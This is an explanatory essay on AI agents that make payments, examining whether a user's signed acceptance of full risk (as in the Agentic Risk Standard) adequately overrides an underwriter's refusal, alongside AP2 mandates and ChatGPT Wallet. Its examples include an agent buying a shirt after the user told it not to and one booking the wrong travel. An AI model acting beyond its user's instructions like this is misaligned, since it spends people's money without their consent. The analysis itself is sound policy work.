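# Human Override of Automated Payment Decisions: Is Accepting the Full Risk an Adequate Safeguard When AI Agents Spend?

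## How AI agents pay and what a human signature does

An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that carries out a task in several steps with little supervision. An agent-initiated payment is one that such a program prepares or sends on a user's behalf. Automated checks, such as fraud filters, spending limits and an insurer's estimate of the risk, screen these payments much as they do ordinary card payments. Some systems also have an override path, which lets a payment go ahead after a check has refused or flagged it. Some of these paths require a person to sign to accept the risk first.

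Suppose Andy asks an AI agent to buy a used camera lens from a dealer abroad, and the job needs $900 of his money before anything ships. The agent finds a lens, agrees on a price and proposes the payment, but an underwriter (a party that estimates the risk of a job, charges a premium and repays covered losses) declines to cover it. Andy can drop the purchase, or he can sign a statement that he bears the whole risk, and the $900 goes out. This example is hypothetical, but the rule comes from *Quantifying Trust* (2026), the paper that sets out the Agentic Risk Standard. After a refusal, the job proceeds only if the user overrides the underwriter and the system records that the user bears the full pre-execution risk. This is the risk of losing the principal, which is the user's own money released to an agent before anyone can check the result.

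Breaking the payment into parts makes it easier to see what the signature does, and therefore whether it protects Andy or anyone else.

### From instruction to dispute

A payment by an AI agent starts with an instruction, which is usually short and leaves many choices open. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) points out that a consumer who tells an agent to book a holiday for under $3,000 has approved a budget but not every choice the agent makes within it. The agent then chooses what to buy. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Shlomit Wagman (2026) imagines a family trip with a $5,000 limit. The agent books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, and it accepts a counteroffer from the airline's agent that quietly drops the checked bags.

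The next step is authorisation, in which the user permits a single purchase or a range of them. This permission can predate the user's latest instruction. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a case in which a user asks an agent for a shirt under $30 but tells it not to buy one. The agent buys it anyway, and the payment goes through because a standing permission from weeks earlier is still valid and the retailer cannot see the newer instruction.

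Then the money moves. Until this point, a mistake has only wasted some of Andy's time. Afterwards he depends on delivery, and he can end up worse off even if delivery goes perfectly. *RAILS* (2026), a paper on verifying agents' work before settlement, describes an agent with valid authorisation that pays an honest merchant. As with Wagman's holiday, the merchant delivers exactly what the agent ordered, but the agent ordered the wrong thing.

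If the user disputes the charge, the evidence tends to be fragmented. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) reports that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. In the shirt case, the retailer, the agent's provider and the payment service may all hold accurate records, but none links the charge to the task. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, a standards body for card payments, is working on a way for the parties to a card payment to look up what the consumer allowed the agent to do.

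### Approving each purchase, or approving in advance

The Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is meant to produce that evidence at the moment of purchase. Google announced it in September 2025 and has since contributed it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for login standards. It centers on the mandate, a signed, machine-readable record of what the user allowed the agent to buy and within what limits. Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, describes mandates as a durable record of consent. The two kinds are the Checkout Mandate, which covers what the user is buying and goes to the merchant, and the Payment Mandate, which covers how the user pays and goes to the companies that handle the money.

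AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* has two modes. With the human present, the user sees the finished basket and approves that basket and its payment. AP2's *Flow Examples* lay out the order of events:

1. The agent assembles a basket, and the merchant signs it.
2. A "trusted surface", such as a confirmation screen, displays the basket and the payment to the user, checks the user's identity (by fingerprint, for example) and signs both mandates.
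3. A credential provider, the company that holds the user's payment details, verifies the Payment Mandate and issues a token, a substitute for those details that works for this purchase.
4. The merchant compares the Checkout Mandate with the basket it signed and starts the payment.
5. Signed receipts go back to the agent and the other parties.

The trusted surface must run on fixed, deterministic code with no language model in it. The protocol's designers treat the agent as a potential attacker, so a screen the agent controls would be a poor place to collect consent.

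When the user will not be present for the purchase, they sign "open" mandates in advance, which set limits instead of naming a basket. Before the user signs, the agent must repeat back what it thinks it is supposed to buy. The agent then shops, and when it finds something that fits, it uses its own key to sign "closed" mandates for that basket. The merchant and the credential provider check the closed mandates against the limits in the open ones. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes typical tasks, such as buying a pair of shoes once the price drops below $100. In one sample, an open mandate allows a single pair of gold sneakers from a single shop and expires after an hour. The agent closes it after 19 seconds, at $199.

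Sneakers are easy to specify because they have a product number. The documentation defines two limits on what an agent may buy: a list of permitted merchants and a list of permitted items, matched by identifier. Developers can add other limits, but each needs a procedure that a program can evaluate. Another documented task is to buy two concert tickets close to the main stage for at most $1,000. Unless "close" is defined in a way that can be checked, that part of the mandate isn't enforced. In the version of this example in AP2 0.1, since replaced, the merchant finds three kinds of seat that fit. The merchant then decides whether to call the user back to pick one or to sell the cheapest tickets that qualify.

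The current version of AP2 keeps the call-back, in which a merchant or credential provider can return an error for an unresolved limit and bring the user back to approve the finished basket. This is the nearest thing in AP2 to an override path, but the returning user is deciding what to buy, whereas Andy faces a party that has assessed the risk and declined to carry it.

### ChatGPT Wallet

Consumer products in late 2026 still tend to require the user's approval for each purchase. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026, its second attempt at agent payments after it shelved checkout inside ChatGPT earlier that year. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) presents it as the first wallet that both keeps card details from the agent and requires a security check for every purchase. It works through "dots", OpenAI's personal agents, and is initially available to adult ChatGPT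 Pro subscribers in the United States with eligible American Express, Mastercard or Visa cards.

The user adds a card once. Before each purchase, the user sees the items, the total and the chosen card, and approves with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that each approval leaves a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy. The card network then issues a token with its own number, security code and expiry date, and the purchase is charged to the real card. That card's protections still apply to eligible disputes, such as one over a defective item. The merchant remains responsible for pricing, delivery and returns.

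*ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a merchant's fraud system may still flag a purchase after the user has approved it, and the purchase is then declined or cancelled. The user's fingerprint therefore doesn't overrule anybody. It responds to an approval prompt, which asks a person to allow or deny one action before it happens. Andy signs later, after someone else has refused, and he knows about that refusal or has at least had the chance to know.

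OpenAI intends to stop asking users about every purchase. In a statement quoted by Steele (2026) in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, it says it expects users to "delegate purchases entirely to their agent" over time. Users would set spending limits, categories or time periods and approve purchases in advance, with safeguards including biometric checks and records of authorisation. Wagman supports this approach, arguing that an agent that needs approval for every purchase is only a faster checkout button. That seems a fair description of the product. Approving purchases in advance also means that users decide before there is a basket to review.

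### Four things one signature can do

A single tap or signature can do four separate jobs, and the systems above combine them differently.

A human signature can prove identity. If Andy's phone scans his face and signs with a key tied to him, others can later verify that this key took part. AP2 also permits an arrangement with weaker proof, in which the company behind the agent signs with its own key after the user consents on the company's screen. That signature shows only that the company vouched for Andy, so others have to trust the company that it was Andy who consented.

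A signature can give permission, but only for what the text Andy signed covers. In Wagman's words, "Authorization to spend is not authorization to judge." A signed mandate can show that the agent had $5,000 to spend on a holiday, but not that it read the family's preferences correctly or worked free of outside incentives.

A signature can also record that somebody disclosed a risk. Under AP2's dispute rules, mandates that pass verification serve as evidence of what each party, including the user, saw. If "nonrefundable" is on the eleventh line of a confirmation screen, the signed record is the same whether or not Andy read that far.

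A human signature can also assign the loss. Under the Agentic Risk Standard, a person who overrides a refusal signs a risk acknowledgement explicitly accepting the full pre-execution risk, though liability rules may determine whether it is enforceable. An approval in ChatGPT Wallet does not change existing card protections. AP2 does not specify who bears the loss. Its current version excludes dispute resolution from its scope, and version 0.1 left liability to each payment network's contracts.

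Approving a purchase can still leave the user bearing the loss, even without a clause about risk. Version 0.1 of AP2 considers an agent that picks blue shoes when the user wanted red. If the user approved the final basket, the merchant holds a signed document that lists the blue shoes. If the agent bought alone, the mismatch between basket and mandate suggests the user was not at fault. The agent made the same mistake in both cases, but a tap that Andy thought of as "yes, go on" has changed his position in a dispute.

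### Four tests of adequacy

Because the jobs are separate, good proof of one is no proof of another. A risk acknowledgement is an adequate safeguard to the extent that it meets four conditions:

1. The right person signed.
2. That person understood the risk.
3. The decisions separate bad payments from good ones.
4. The loss falls on someone able to prevent or bear it.

Cryptography can help a great deal with the first condition but hardly at all with the other three. The second depends on what the person understood, which no signed record can prove.

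The third is about results, and a made-up example shows why it needs its own test. An automated check refuses 100 payments, of which 60 are bad and 40 are false alarms. A person who approves 90% of them, regardless of whether they are good or bad, releases 54 bad payments and 36 good ones. The released payments are still 60% bad, so the signatures have added no information. The unsafe approval rate, the share of requests deserving refusal that were approved, is 90%. A more careful person who approves 90% of the good payments and 10% of the bad ones releases 36 good and 6 bad.

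Whether an override is worth having then depends on the stakes. If each bad payment loses $900, the careful person's six mistakes cost $5,400. To break even, each of the 36 rescued purchases must be worth at least $150 more to the buyer than its price. For the careless person, who may sign the same words just as sincerely, the figure is $1,350.

The fourth condition concerns who can prevent a loss or bear it, and these can be different parties. Wagman suggests settling in advance who carries a loss, for example by finding which party can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. That might be the agent's provider, whose model misread the request. An underwriter may be poorly placed to prevent a given failure but able to absorb the loss, because it collects premiums from many jobs. Andy could have prevented this loss by stopping, if he had some way to tell that the underwriter was right. Whether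 he can bear it depends on how much $900 matters to him.

### Personal money and company money

Andy owns the money, makes the decision and takes the loss. That gives him a reason to be careful, though nobody else has to agree before he signs. An employee who signs for a company is in a different position. *RAILS* gives the example of a procurement agent that reads a specification, decides that a $40,000 part qualifies and releases the payment. Suppose a check stops that payment and a purchasing manager overrules it by accepting "the full risk".

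It is unclear whether the manager or the company bears that risk. If the words bind the manager personally, the loss may fall on someone who cannot pay $40,000. If they bind the company, the manager is risking none of their own money, though perhaps their job. The first test also changes, because the right person to approve a consumer's payment is the owner of the money, while a company's payment needs someone with authority to commit that amount, and a fingerprint does not show that the person has that authority.

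Unlike Andy, companies can make rules for their own signatories. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that an organisation using agents define its high-consequence actions, such as a purchase or bid above a certain value, and build in points where the agent stops for human review, though this reduces speed and scale. Such a threshold determines which payments reach a person, but it does not ensure that the manager who receives the $40,000 request knows enough about the part to refuse it.

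## How the acknowledgement of full risk works in the Agentic Risk Standard

The Agentic Risk Standard appeared on 8 April 2026. Its designers, from Microsoft Research, Columbia University, Google DeepMind, Virtuals Protocol and a startup called T54 Labs, borrowed from older trades in which customers also pay before they can judge the result. A builder, for example, may post a performance bond, which pays the client if the work goes unfinished. Better AI models still fail, though less often, and a user who has handed over $900 wants to know what happens to the money when they do. In *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, Lichtenberg (2026) quotes one of the designers, Wenyue Hua, describing a protocol in which "user protection is deterministic, not probabilistic".

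That is a fair description of a job an underwriter has agreed to cover. The outcome after an override is also deterministic, because the standard returns none of the principal to the user if the job fails.

### Fees and principal

Some jobs require only a fee from the user. If Andy wants an agent to make a slide deck, he puts the fee in escrow, where software holds it and neither side can spend it. An evaluator checks the deck against the signed agreement. If the deck passes, the fee goes to the agent's provider. If it fails, Andy gets the fee back and has lost only time.

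Escrow can't protect the principal in the same way, because money held in escrow can't buy a lens. For jobs that need principal, the standard keeps the fee in escrow and adds two optional protections, an underwriter's cover and collateral. Collateral is money that the provider locks up at the underwriter's demand and forfeits if a covered failure occurs. Without collateral, a provider can lose at most its fee under the standard.

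The underwriter repays losses only up to a ceiling and only for the kinds of failure named in the policy, and somebody has to verify that such a failure occurred. *RAILS* points out that standards of this kind leave verification to a separate layer, which the designers of RAILS are offering to supply. The same verification determines whether Andy gets his fee back after an override, but it can't get him the principal back.

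### A ten-dollar exchange

The specification's running example also has a user called Andy, with much less at stake. He asks an assistant agent that works for him to change $10 into Canadian dollars. A second agent, run by the provider, does the exchange. Capital letters mark the formal states of the job.

1. The assistant sends the request, with a deadline and an offered fee of $0.50. The provider asks for $2.00 and the assistant accepts. Both sign the agreement, and every later message carries its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text.
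2. The assistant puts the $2.00 in escrow.
3. The provider asks the underwriter to cover the release of the $10, which moves the job from UW_AWAIT_REQUEST to UW_REVIEW.
4. The underwriter approves, at a premium of $0.20 and on condition that the provider posts $1 of collateral. The job waits in PREMIUM_PENDING.
5. Andy pays the $0.20, and the job moves to COLLATERAL_REQUESTED.
6. If the provider locks up the $1, the job moves to APPROVAL_PENDING. If the provider refuses, it moves to OVERRIDE_PENDING.
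7. In OVERRIDE_PENDING Andy can cancel, which ends the job, or proceed, which puts it in APPROVAL_PENDING, exactly where a covered job would be.
8. Once the necessary approvals are in, the settlement layer (the software that moves the money) releases the $10. The provider makes the exchange at a bank and submits the receipt, and the evaluator checks it.

Suppose the exchange goes wrong and the $10 disappears. If Andy has cover, he gets his fee back and files a claim, and the underwriter repays him up to the policy's limit. After an override, he still gets back the $2.00 fee, which the provider had not yet earned, but he loses the $10.

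### What opens the override path

Refused collateral is one of three events that lead to OVERRIDE_PENDING. The underwriter can also reject the job outright, and Andy can decline the premium. The specification has no message for declining a premium; if Andy doesn't pay, the job counts as rejected. Andy signs the same acknowledgement in all three cases, although his position is quite different in each.

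When Andy declines a premium, he knows its price. Paying $0.20 to protect $10 is worthwhile, on average, if the chance of losing the whole sum is above 2% and the policy would repay all of it. Andy may have good reason to think his risk is lower, and he may be right that the underwriter charges too much, since insurers that can't tell safe jobs from risky ones tend to overcharge the safe ones. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a paper on how to price cover for AI agents, models an insurer that charges a flat price for a product. In the model, customers who use agents for low-risk work such as document processing subsidise those who use them for financial operations, by $17,000 to $20,000 per episode, and then leave the pool. People who decline a premium may therefore have safer jobs than average.

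A rejection by the underwriter, by contrast, is a bad sign, because a specialist in estimating risk has assessed the job and doesn't want it at the prices it can charge. A provider's refusal to post collateral may be a worse sign, because the provider knows its own agent better than an outsider does and won't stake $1 on it. But the provider might just be short of cash or unwilling to tie up money for a $2.00 fee, and Andy can't tell the reason from the refusal alone.

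The table of states places one limit on overrides. After the underwriter rejects a job, the job moves to OVERRIDE_PENDING only "if allowed", and otherwise it ends. A company that adopts the standard could therefore make its underwriter's refusals final. The table sets no such condition for refused collateral.

How often people reach this path depends largely on whether underwriters will insure agents' jobs. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes an insurance market that isn't ready for them. Insurers already carry considerable risk from AI agents under existing policies that weren't priced for it, and they are adding exclusions. Agents' capabilities also seem to be growing faster than their reliability. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* would limit ordinary cover to work where the tasks, the permissions and the ways it can lose money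 are specified, such as translation or compliance review. A personal assistant that buys whatever its owner asks for doesn't fit that description well.

The standard's designers also expect pricing to be the hard part, and they describe the bottleneck as risk modelling rather than the mechanics of settlement. T54's founder, Chandler Fang, told Lichtenberg that the paper is a "first step" and that more detailed risk models will follow. Until those models exist, the override could easily be the usual way to release principal, because the standard offers no other route for a job without cover.

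### Who has to agree before the money moves

Two rules control the release of the principal. The first concerns approvals:

ReleaseAuth = A and (U or H)

Here A is the signature of Andy's assistant, U is the underwriter's approval and H is Andy's own signature. If Andy deals with the provider without an assistant, A counts as given. So either Andy or the underwriter has to approve, and the assistant must approve as well if there is one.

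The second rule adds a condition about risk:

ReleaseReady = ReleaseAuth and (CoverageBound or OverrideAck)

CoverageBound is true when the underwriter has approved and Andy has paid the premium. OverrideAck is true when Andy's signed decision to proceed at his own risk is on record. The settlement layer must also check that the amount and the destination match the agreement.

For a covered job, the underwriter's approval supplies U, and that approval and the premium together make CoverageBound true. Andy has to sign the premium payment but doesn't need to approve the release. The underwriter, an outside party, has assessed the job and stands to lose money if the assessment is wrong.

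Now suppose the underwriter rejects the job. U and CoverageBound are both false, and the two rules shrink to

ReleaseReady = A and H and OverrideAck

Andy supplies both H and OverrideAck. The only other signature comes from his assistant, which acts on his behalf and may have picked the provider. (If Andy has no assistant, he is the only signatory on his side.) Although the formula lists them separately, the approvals that replace the underwriter's provide no second opinion, because they all come from Andy or his own software.

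The specification puts Andy's two signatures in separate messages, one to accept the risk and another to approve the release. That separation could be useful if it made him think twice, but the rules set no waiting period between the messages and don't require separate screens, so a wallet could collect both signatures with one tap.

Lichtenberg reports Fang's complaint that today's financial system can only push all liability back onto a human. The standard changes this for covered jobs, but it still leaves all liability for overridden jobs with a human, with better documentation.

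### What the signature records

After a refusal, the human decides whether the job proceeds by signing a message called OverrideDecision. Its four required fields are the job's identifier, the agreement's hash, the choice to proceed or cancel, and the human's signature. Because the hash ties the signature to one exact agreement, nobody can later attach Andy's consent to a different sum or destination. A signed choice to proceed is therefore solid proof that a particular key accepted the risk of a particular job.

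The message is weak proof that Andy knew what he was accepting. It has no field for what his screen displayed, and it doesn't include an estimate of the chance of failure or a reason for the refusal. It also doesn't identify which of the three events opened the path, although an investigator could work that out from earlier messages in the log. A developer could add any of this information, but the standard doesn't require it.

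Part of the problem is the underwriter's message, UWDecision. It contains a verdict and, if the verdict is favourable, a premium and any demand for collateral. It has no field for a reason or a risk estimate, so a wallet would have no explanation of a rejection to show Andy. Elsewhere in the standard, a provider that turns down a request at the outset may give a reason, and anyone who cancels an agreed job must give one, but the underwriter's reasons would be the most useful to Andy.

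Under the pricing rule in the standard's simulation, the premium can fall as the risk rises, so it isn't a reliable signal of danger. The rule first sets collateral as a share of the principal that rises steeply with the estimated risk, then charges a premium for the remaining exposure. Suppose a purchase costs $900, collateral is half the principal when the estimated chance of failure is 20%, the steepness setting is 10, and there is no markup. At a 5% chance of failure, the underwriter asks the provider for $164 of collateral and Andy for a premium of about $37. At a 50% chance, it asks for $857 of collateral and a premium of only about $21, because the collateral covers nearly all of its potential loss. But if the provider refuses to post that collateral, Andy faces a purchase with a 50% chance of failure after being quoted a low premium.

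The collateral demand is a much better signal than the premium because, under this rule, it always rises with the estimated risk. The standard doesn't require wallets to display the demand, but a wallet could show Andy this message before he signs: "The underwriter wanted the seller to put up $857 of your $900, and the seller refused."

### When Andy has already paid for cover

The rules also have a gap in the case that the running example describes. Andy pays the premium before the provider decides about the collateral. If the provider then refuses, CoverageBound remains true, because its formal definition requires only the underwriter's approval and Andy's payment, and both are still on record.

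This can't be what the designers intended. Elsewhere they make cover depend on the provider's agreement to post collateral, and in their simulation a user who overrides a collateral refusal has no cover and pays no premium. The order of states gives some protection, since the job waits in OVERRIDE_PENDING until Andy signs. But a developer who relied on the ReleaseReady formula alone would release the $10 with neither valid cover nor an acknowledgement of risk. Defining CoverageBound to require locked collateral whenever the underwriter demands it would fix the problem.

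Even if everything works as intended, the records conflict when Andy chooses to proceed. One shows that he paid for cover that the underwriter had approved, and another shows that he accepted the full risk. The standard also doesn't settle what happens to his premium. Its procedure for unwinding payments applies to cancelled jobs, not to jobs that continue after an override, and even for cancelled jobs the agreement determines whether Andy gets a refund. His premium is only twenty cents, but at the same rate he would pay $18 for cover on a $900 lens, and he could reasonably argue that this had bought him some protection.

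### What the simulation tested

The designers tested the standard in a simulation of 5,000 jobs with no human participants, and they state that they did not try to match real-world rates. For each job, the program drew a principal (median about $55, with a long tail of larger sums) and a probability of failure, which averaged 0.15. The simulated user estimated that probability from a noisy memory of 100 past transactions with the provider, and bought cover if the expected loss, adjusted for the user's attitude to risk, was greater than the premium.

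In one set of runs, the designers varied the loading, the markup an underwriter adds to its expected payout to cover costs and profit. With no loading, the option to buy cover reduced users' average loss by 61% compared with a market without underwriters. With a loading of 1, which doubles the premium, the reduction was only 24%, because the share of users who bought cover fell from about 45% to 13%.

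An underwriter could not sustain the 61% figure. With no loading, the simulated underwriter finished 1,412 below zero, and in these runs it needed a loading of at least 0.1 to finish above zero. When the designers made the underwriter bad at spotting risk, users' losses fell by as much as 91%, because cover was cheap and most users bought it, but the underwriter finished as much as 67,483 below zero. A real underwriter would have stopped paying claims long before that. The loss figures also leave out the premiums users paid, so they overstate how much better off users were.

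Still, the simulation supports the modest claim that cover can shift losses away from users if someone can price it. It offers much less support for the override path. When a simulated provider refuses to post collateral, the user overrides the refusal with a probability of 0.5, whether the risk is 2% or 60% and whether the amount is $20 or $2,000. After weighing a premium against 100 past results, the user decides at random whether to risk the entire principal.

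This assumption also matters for another reported benefit. In the runs that varied the loading, failures fell by between 12% and 23%, which the designers credit to collateral keeping risky jobs from running. Nothing in the simulation makes a job more likely to succeed once it starts, so failures can fall only because some jobs never start. That happens only when a provider refuses collateral and the user then declines to override. If every user overrode, the benefit would be zero. The size of the safety effect therefore depends directly on how often users override, a figure that the designers chose and that only a study of real people could supply.

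### Which jobs end up on the override path

The simulation's rules also imply that overridden jobs are worse than average, even if users don't seek out risk. The following illustration applies those rules to 2,000 invented jobs, half with a 5% chance of failure and half with a 30% chance. It assumes that the underwriter knows the true risk p and that every user wants cover. The underwriter demands collateral equal to this share of the principal:

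share = 1 / (1 + exp(−10 × (p − 0.20)))

The provider refuses with a probability of 0.1 plus 0.8 times that share, so it refuses larger demands more often. When providers refuse, half of their users override.

| | 5% chance of failure | 30% chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Collateral demanded, as a share of principal | 18% | 73% |
| Provider posts collateral | 754 | 315 |
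| Provider refuses | 246 | 685 |
| User overrides the refusal | 123 | 342 |
| Overridden jobs that fail | 6 | 103 |
| Jobs with posted collateral that fail | 38 | 95 |

About 23% of overridden jobs fail, compared with about 12% of jobs with posted collateral, so users who override face nearly twice the risk and have no cover. Overridden jobs fail more often because riskier jobs lead to higher collateral demands, which are more likely to be refused, and users then override those refusals.

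This could easily mislead a careful person. The average failure rate across all 2,000 jobs is 17.5%. If Andy used that rate to judge an overridden $900 purchase, he would expect to lose about $158 on average, when the right figure is about $211. He would need to know that the refusal is evidence of higher risk, and roughly how strong that evidence is.

Refusals also stop good jobs, which is the reason to have an override. The users who don't override in this illustration avoid 109 failures, but they give up more than 350 jobs that would have gone well. If users could tell the safer jobs from the riskier ones, they could do much better than choosing at random. Suppose they overrode 90% of the refusals on the safer jobs and 10% on the riskier ones. They would then run 290 of the refused jobs, and only about 11% would fail, which is slightly lower than the failure rate for jobs with collateral.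 However, the four fields of OverrideDecision contain nothing that would help users tell the jobs apart.

Real providers can learn how their customers behave, whereas the illustration has them refuse by formula. An easy override makes refusing more attractive. Take the $900 purchase with a 30% chance of failure, where the underwriter wants $658 of collateral. If the provider posts it, it forfeits about $197 on average. If it refuses, it risks no collateral and still earns its fee whenever the user overrides and the job succeeds. Refusing pays better for any fee below about $282 when no user can override, and for any fee below about $564 when half of them do. (This ignores reputation and the cost of tying up money, which would push in opposite directions.) The designers list this kind of strategic behaviour among the questions for later research. If it turned out to be common, the override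 would produce more refusals as well as letting some users past them, because providers could count on customers like Andy to carry the risk.

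## Three views on whether the acknowledgement is enough

People who work on payments and automation disagree about whether Andy should be able to accept that risk by signing. Some would accept the signature of any competent adult. Others would accept it only for risky payments, and only from someone who has seen what could go wrong. Critics think the signature mostly determines who gets the blame and leaves the payment as dangerous as before.

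### The case for letting people sign

Competent adults often take uninsured risks. They lend money to relatives, buy concert tickets from strangers and turn down the extra insurance on a rental car. On this view, Andy's decision to buy the lens is no different. The $900 is his, he knows that an underwriter won't cover it, and a rule that stopped him would replace his tolerance for risk with someone else's. He may also know things the underwriter doesn't, for instance that he has bought from this dealer twice before.

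Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, gives the general form of this argument before criticising overrides. Fixed rules are consistent because they treat everyone alike, but they can't adapt to unusual cases. Discretion lets a decision fit a person's circumstances. Green has judges and welfare officials in mind, but the argument seems stronger for Andy, who is deciding about his own money.

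Underwriters can also be too cautious. *Quantifying Trust* warns that an underwriter who overestimates risk burdens good providers with unnecessary collateral, and its simulation models this error with a false-positive rate. If a $900 purchase has a 5% chance of failure and the false-positive rate is 20%, the underwriter puts the chance of failure at 24% (the true 5%, plus a fifth of the other 95%). Under the pricing rule described earlier, the collateral demand rises from $164 to $539, and the simulated provider's chance of refusing it rises from 25% to 58%. Without an override, more than half of these purchases would stop, although 95% of them would have gone well.

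A signature also has practical merits. It settles who will bear any loss before the payment is made, and it leaves a record, so there is no need to argue later about whether Andy knew he had no cover. *Quantifying Trust* points out that in most current deployments users pay upfront and bear whatever risk is left. A user who signs an acknowledgement has at least been told this.

The Agentic Risk Standard offers the override only as a way to proceed without cover and does not argue that it protects users enough. Its claims about protection concern covered jobs, and it treats liability and consumer protection law as a separate source of remedies. Anyone who thinks the acknowledgement is sufficient therefore has to make that argument themselves, and it depends on Andy knowing the risk. If he knows that he has no cover but can't tell whether the chance of failure is 5% or 50%, it is a stretch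 to say he knows the risk.

### The case for signing under conditions

Lawyers, regulators and banks tend to support human approval, but with conditions. In *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (June 2026), the law firm Goodwin tells companies that "a voice prompt or checkbox is not enough". It says the record should show what the consumer reviewed and authorised, when, and under what conditions. It also recommends a pause-and-confirm step for higher-risk payments, such as those involving an unusual merchant or amount.

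In one of Goodwin's examples, an agent books a connecting flight that meets every preference the user selected but leaves the passenger only an hour to clear customs and recheck bags. An "I accept the risk" box would look the same for this booking as for an excellent one. A screen that showed the one-hour connection would give the user a chance to catch the mistake. By the same reasoning, Andy's acknowledgement should state the amount he could lose, the reason for the refusal and how often similar jobs fail.

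However, Goodwin's advice to agents' providers and merchants is meant to help them defend an authorisation that a customer disputes. A provider could win that dispute with a detailed record that had not helped the customer decide.

Singapore has the clearest official version of this view. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by IMDA, the government body responsible for the digital economy, advises organisations to require human approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, including payments above a set amount. IMDA accepts that people can't continuously oversee everything agents do at scale. Because people also tend to trust automated systems too readily, which is known as automation bias, it recommends regular audits of the human oversight itself. Organisations would monitor how often reviewers override the system and how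 quickly they respond, which should expose reviewers who approve every request within seconds.

Singapore's central bank published a related proposal in July 2026, written with eight companies including HSBC and Visa. PYMNTS's *Your Bank's AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* describes four possible outcomes when an agent proposes an action: the system executes it, executes it and flags it for review, pauses it for a person to approve, or denies it. The proposal isn't binding, and Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) adds that it doesn't anticipate future guidance. It usefully differs from the Agentic Risk Standard in that people decide only the cases the automated check leaves open and denial is a separate outcome, whereas under the standard a denial can itself become a question for Andy.

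Other institutions that support "human override" seem to mean something different by it than Andy does. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), a staff note published by the International Monetary Fund, recommends human approval for high-risk or high-value payments, along with manual overrides and "kill switches". JPMorganChase, in a comment to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, lists human override mechanisms alongside circuit breakers. In both cases the override appears to be a way for a person to stop an agent, whereas Andy's override releases a payment that an underwriter has declined to back. Stopping a good payment usually just delays it, but releasing a bad one can lose the whole principal, so supporting the first kind of override doesn't imply supporting Andy's.

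Supporters of human approval also acknowledge its limits. Davidovic and Tourpe note that waiting for a person can leave a payment system short of funds when it needs them. They add in a footnote that human involvement is not enough on its own, particularly when time is short or failures cluster. They want automated safeguards as well as a person, whereas Andy signs because the main safeguard, the underwriter's cover, is missing.

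### The case that a signature mostly moves blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the pattern that critics fear. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but here the person protects the system.

Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, and managers had ignored recurring trouble with the filters that set off the accident.

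Her second example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the plane. American news coverage focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors on that model. Under the certification rules, an autopilot counted as working correctly if it gave the pilot a specified time to take over, so the pilot was the only part of the system that could officially have failed.

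The override is similar. Once Andy signs, the standard has worked as designed whatever happens to his $900, because the underwriter declined the job and the log contains a valid signature. Like the operators in the control room, he has to act on poor information because the underwriter's message has no field for a reason.

The comparison has limits. Elish is writing about public blame, not legal liability, and does not think every automated system creates a moral crumple zone. When a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, press coverage blamed the computer, and the lawsuits targeted the manufacturer. Unlike the pilots, Andy can cancel and lose only the purchase. But Elish also observes that people who believe they are at fault may not use the legal rights they have, so a signed statement that he accepts the "full" risk could discourage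 Andy from pursuing a claim he would win.

Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and found two flaws. People can't reliably do the oversight that the policies require, and relying on it makes faulty systems look safe enough to adopt. Green argues that officials who want overrides because an algorithm makes too many mistakes should improve the algorithm or stop using it. For payments, this means that an underwriter who refuses many good jobs needs a better risk model, and an agent that loses the principal in 30% of its jobs shouldn't handle principal. An override lets companies launch without fixing either problem and cite the user's consent.

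Green's example of misplaced blame comes from Detroit, where police arrested a man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him. The police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the investigators. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

This argument doesn't fully apply to payments either, because judges and police officers make decisions about other people, while Andy bears his own losses and can refuse to use an agent. Green also calls it an open empirical question how far better design could improve oversight. He asks institutions to show that oversight works before they rely on it. For payments, the company offering the override would have to show this.

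Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, writes that approval of every purchase "will not last, and it shouldn't". Once people approve instructions in advance, nobody signs at the moment of payment, so someone has to decide beforehand who carries a loss. She lists five candidates: a user whose instruction was vague, an AI provider whose model misunderstood it, a merchant whose own agent bargained the user into a worse deal, a platform that put poor options at the top, and the company that processed the payment.

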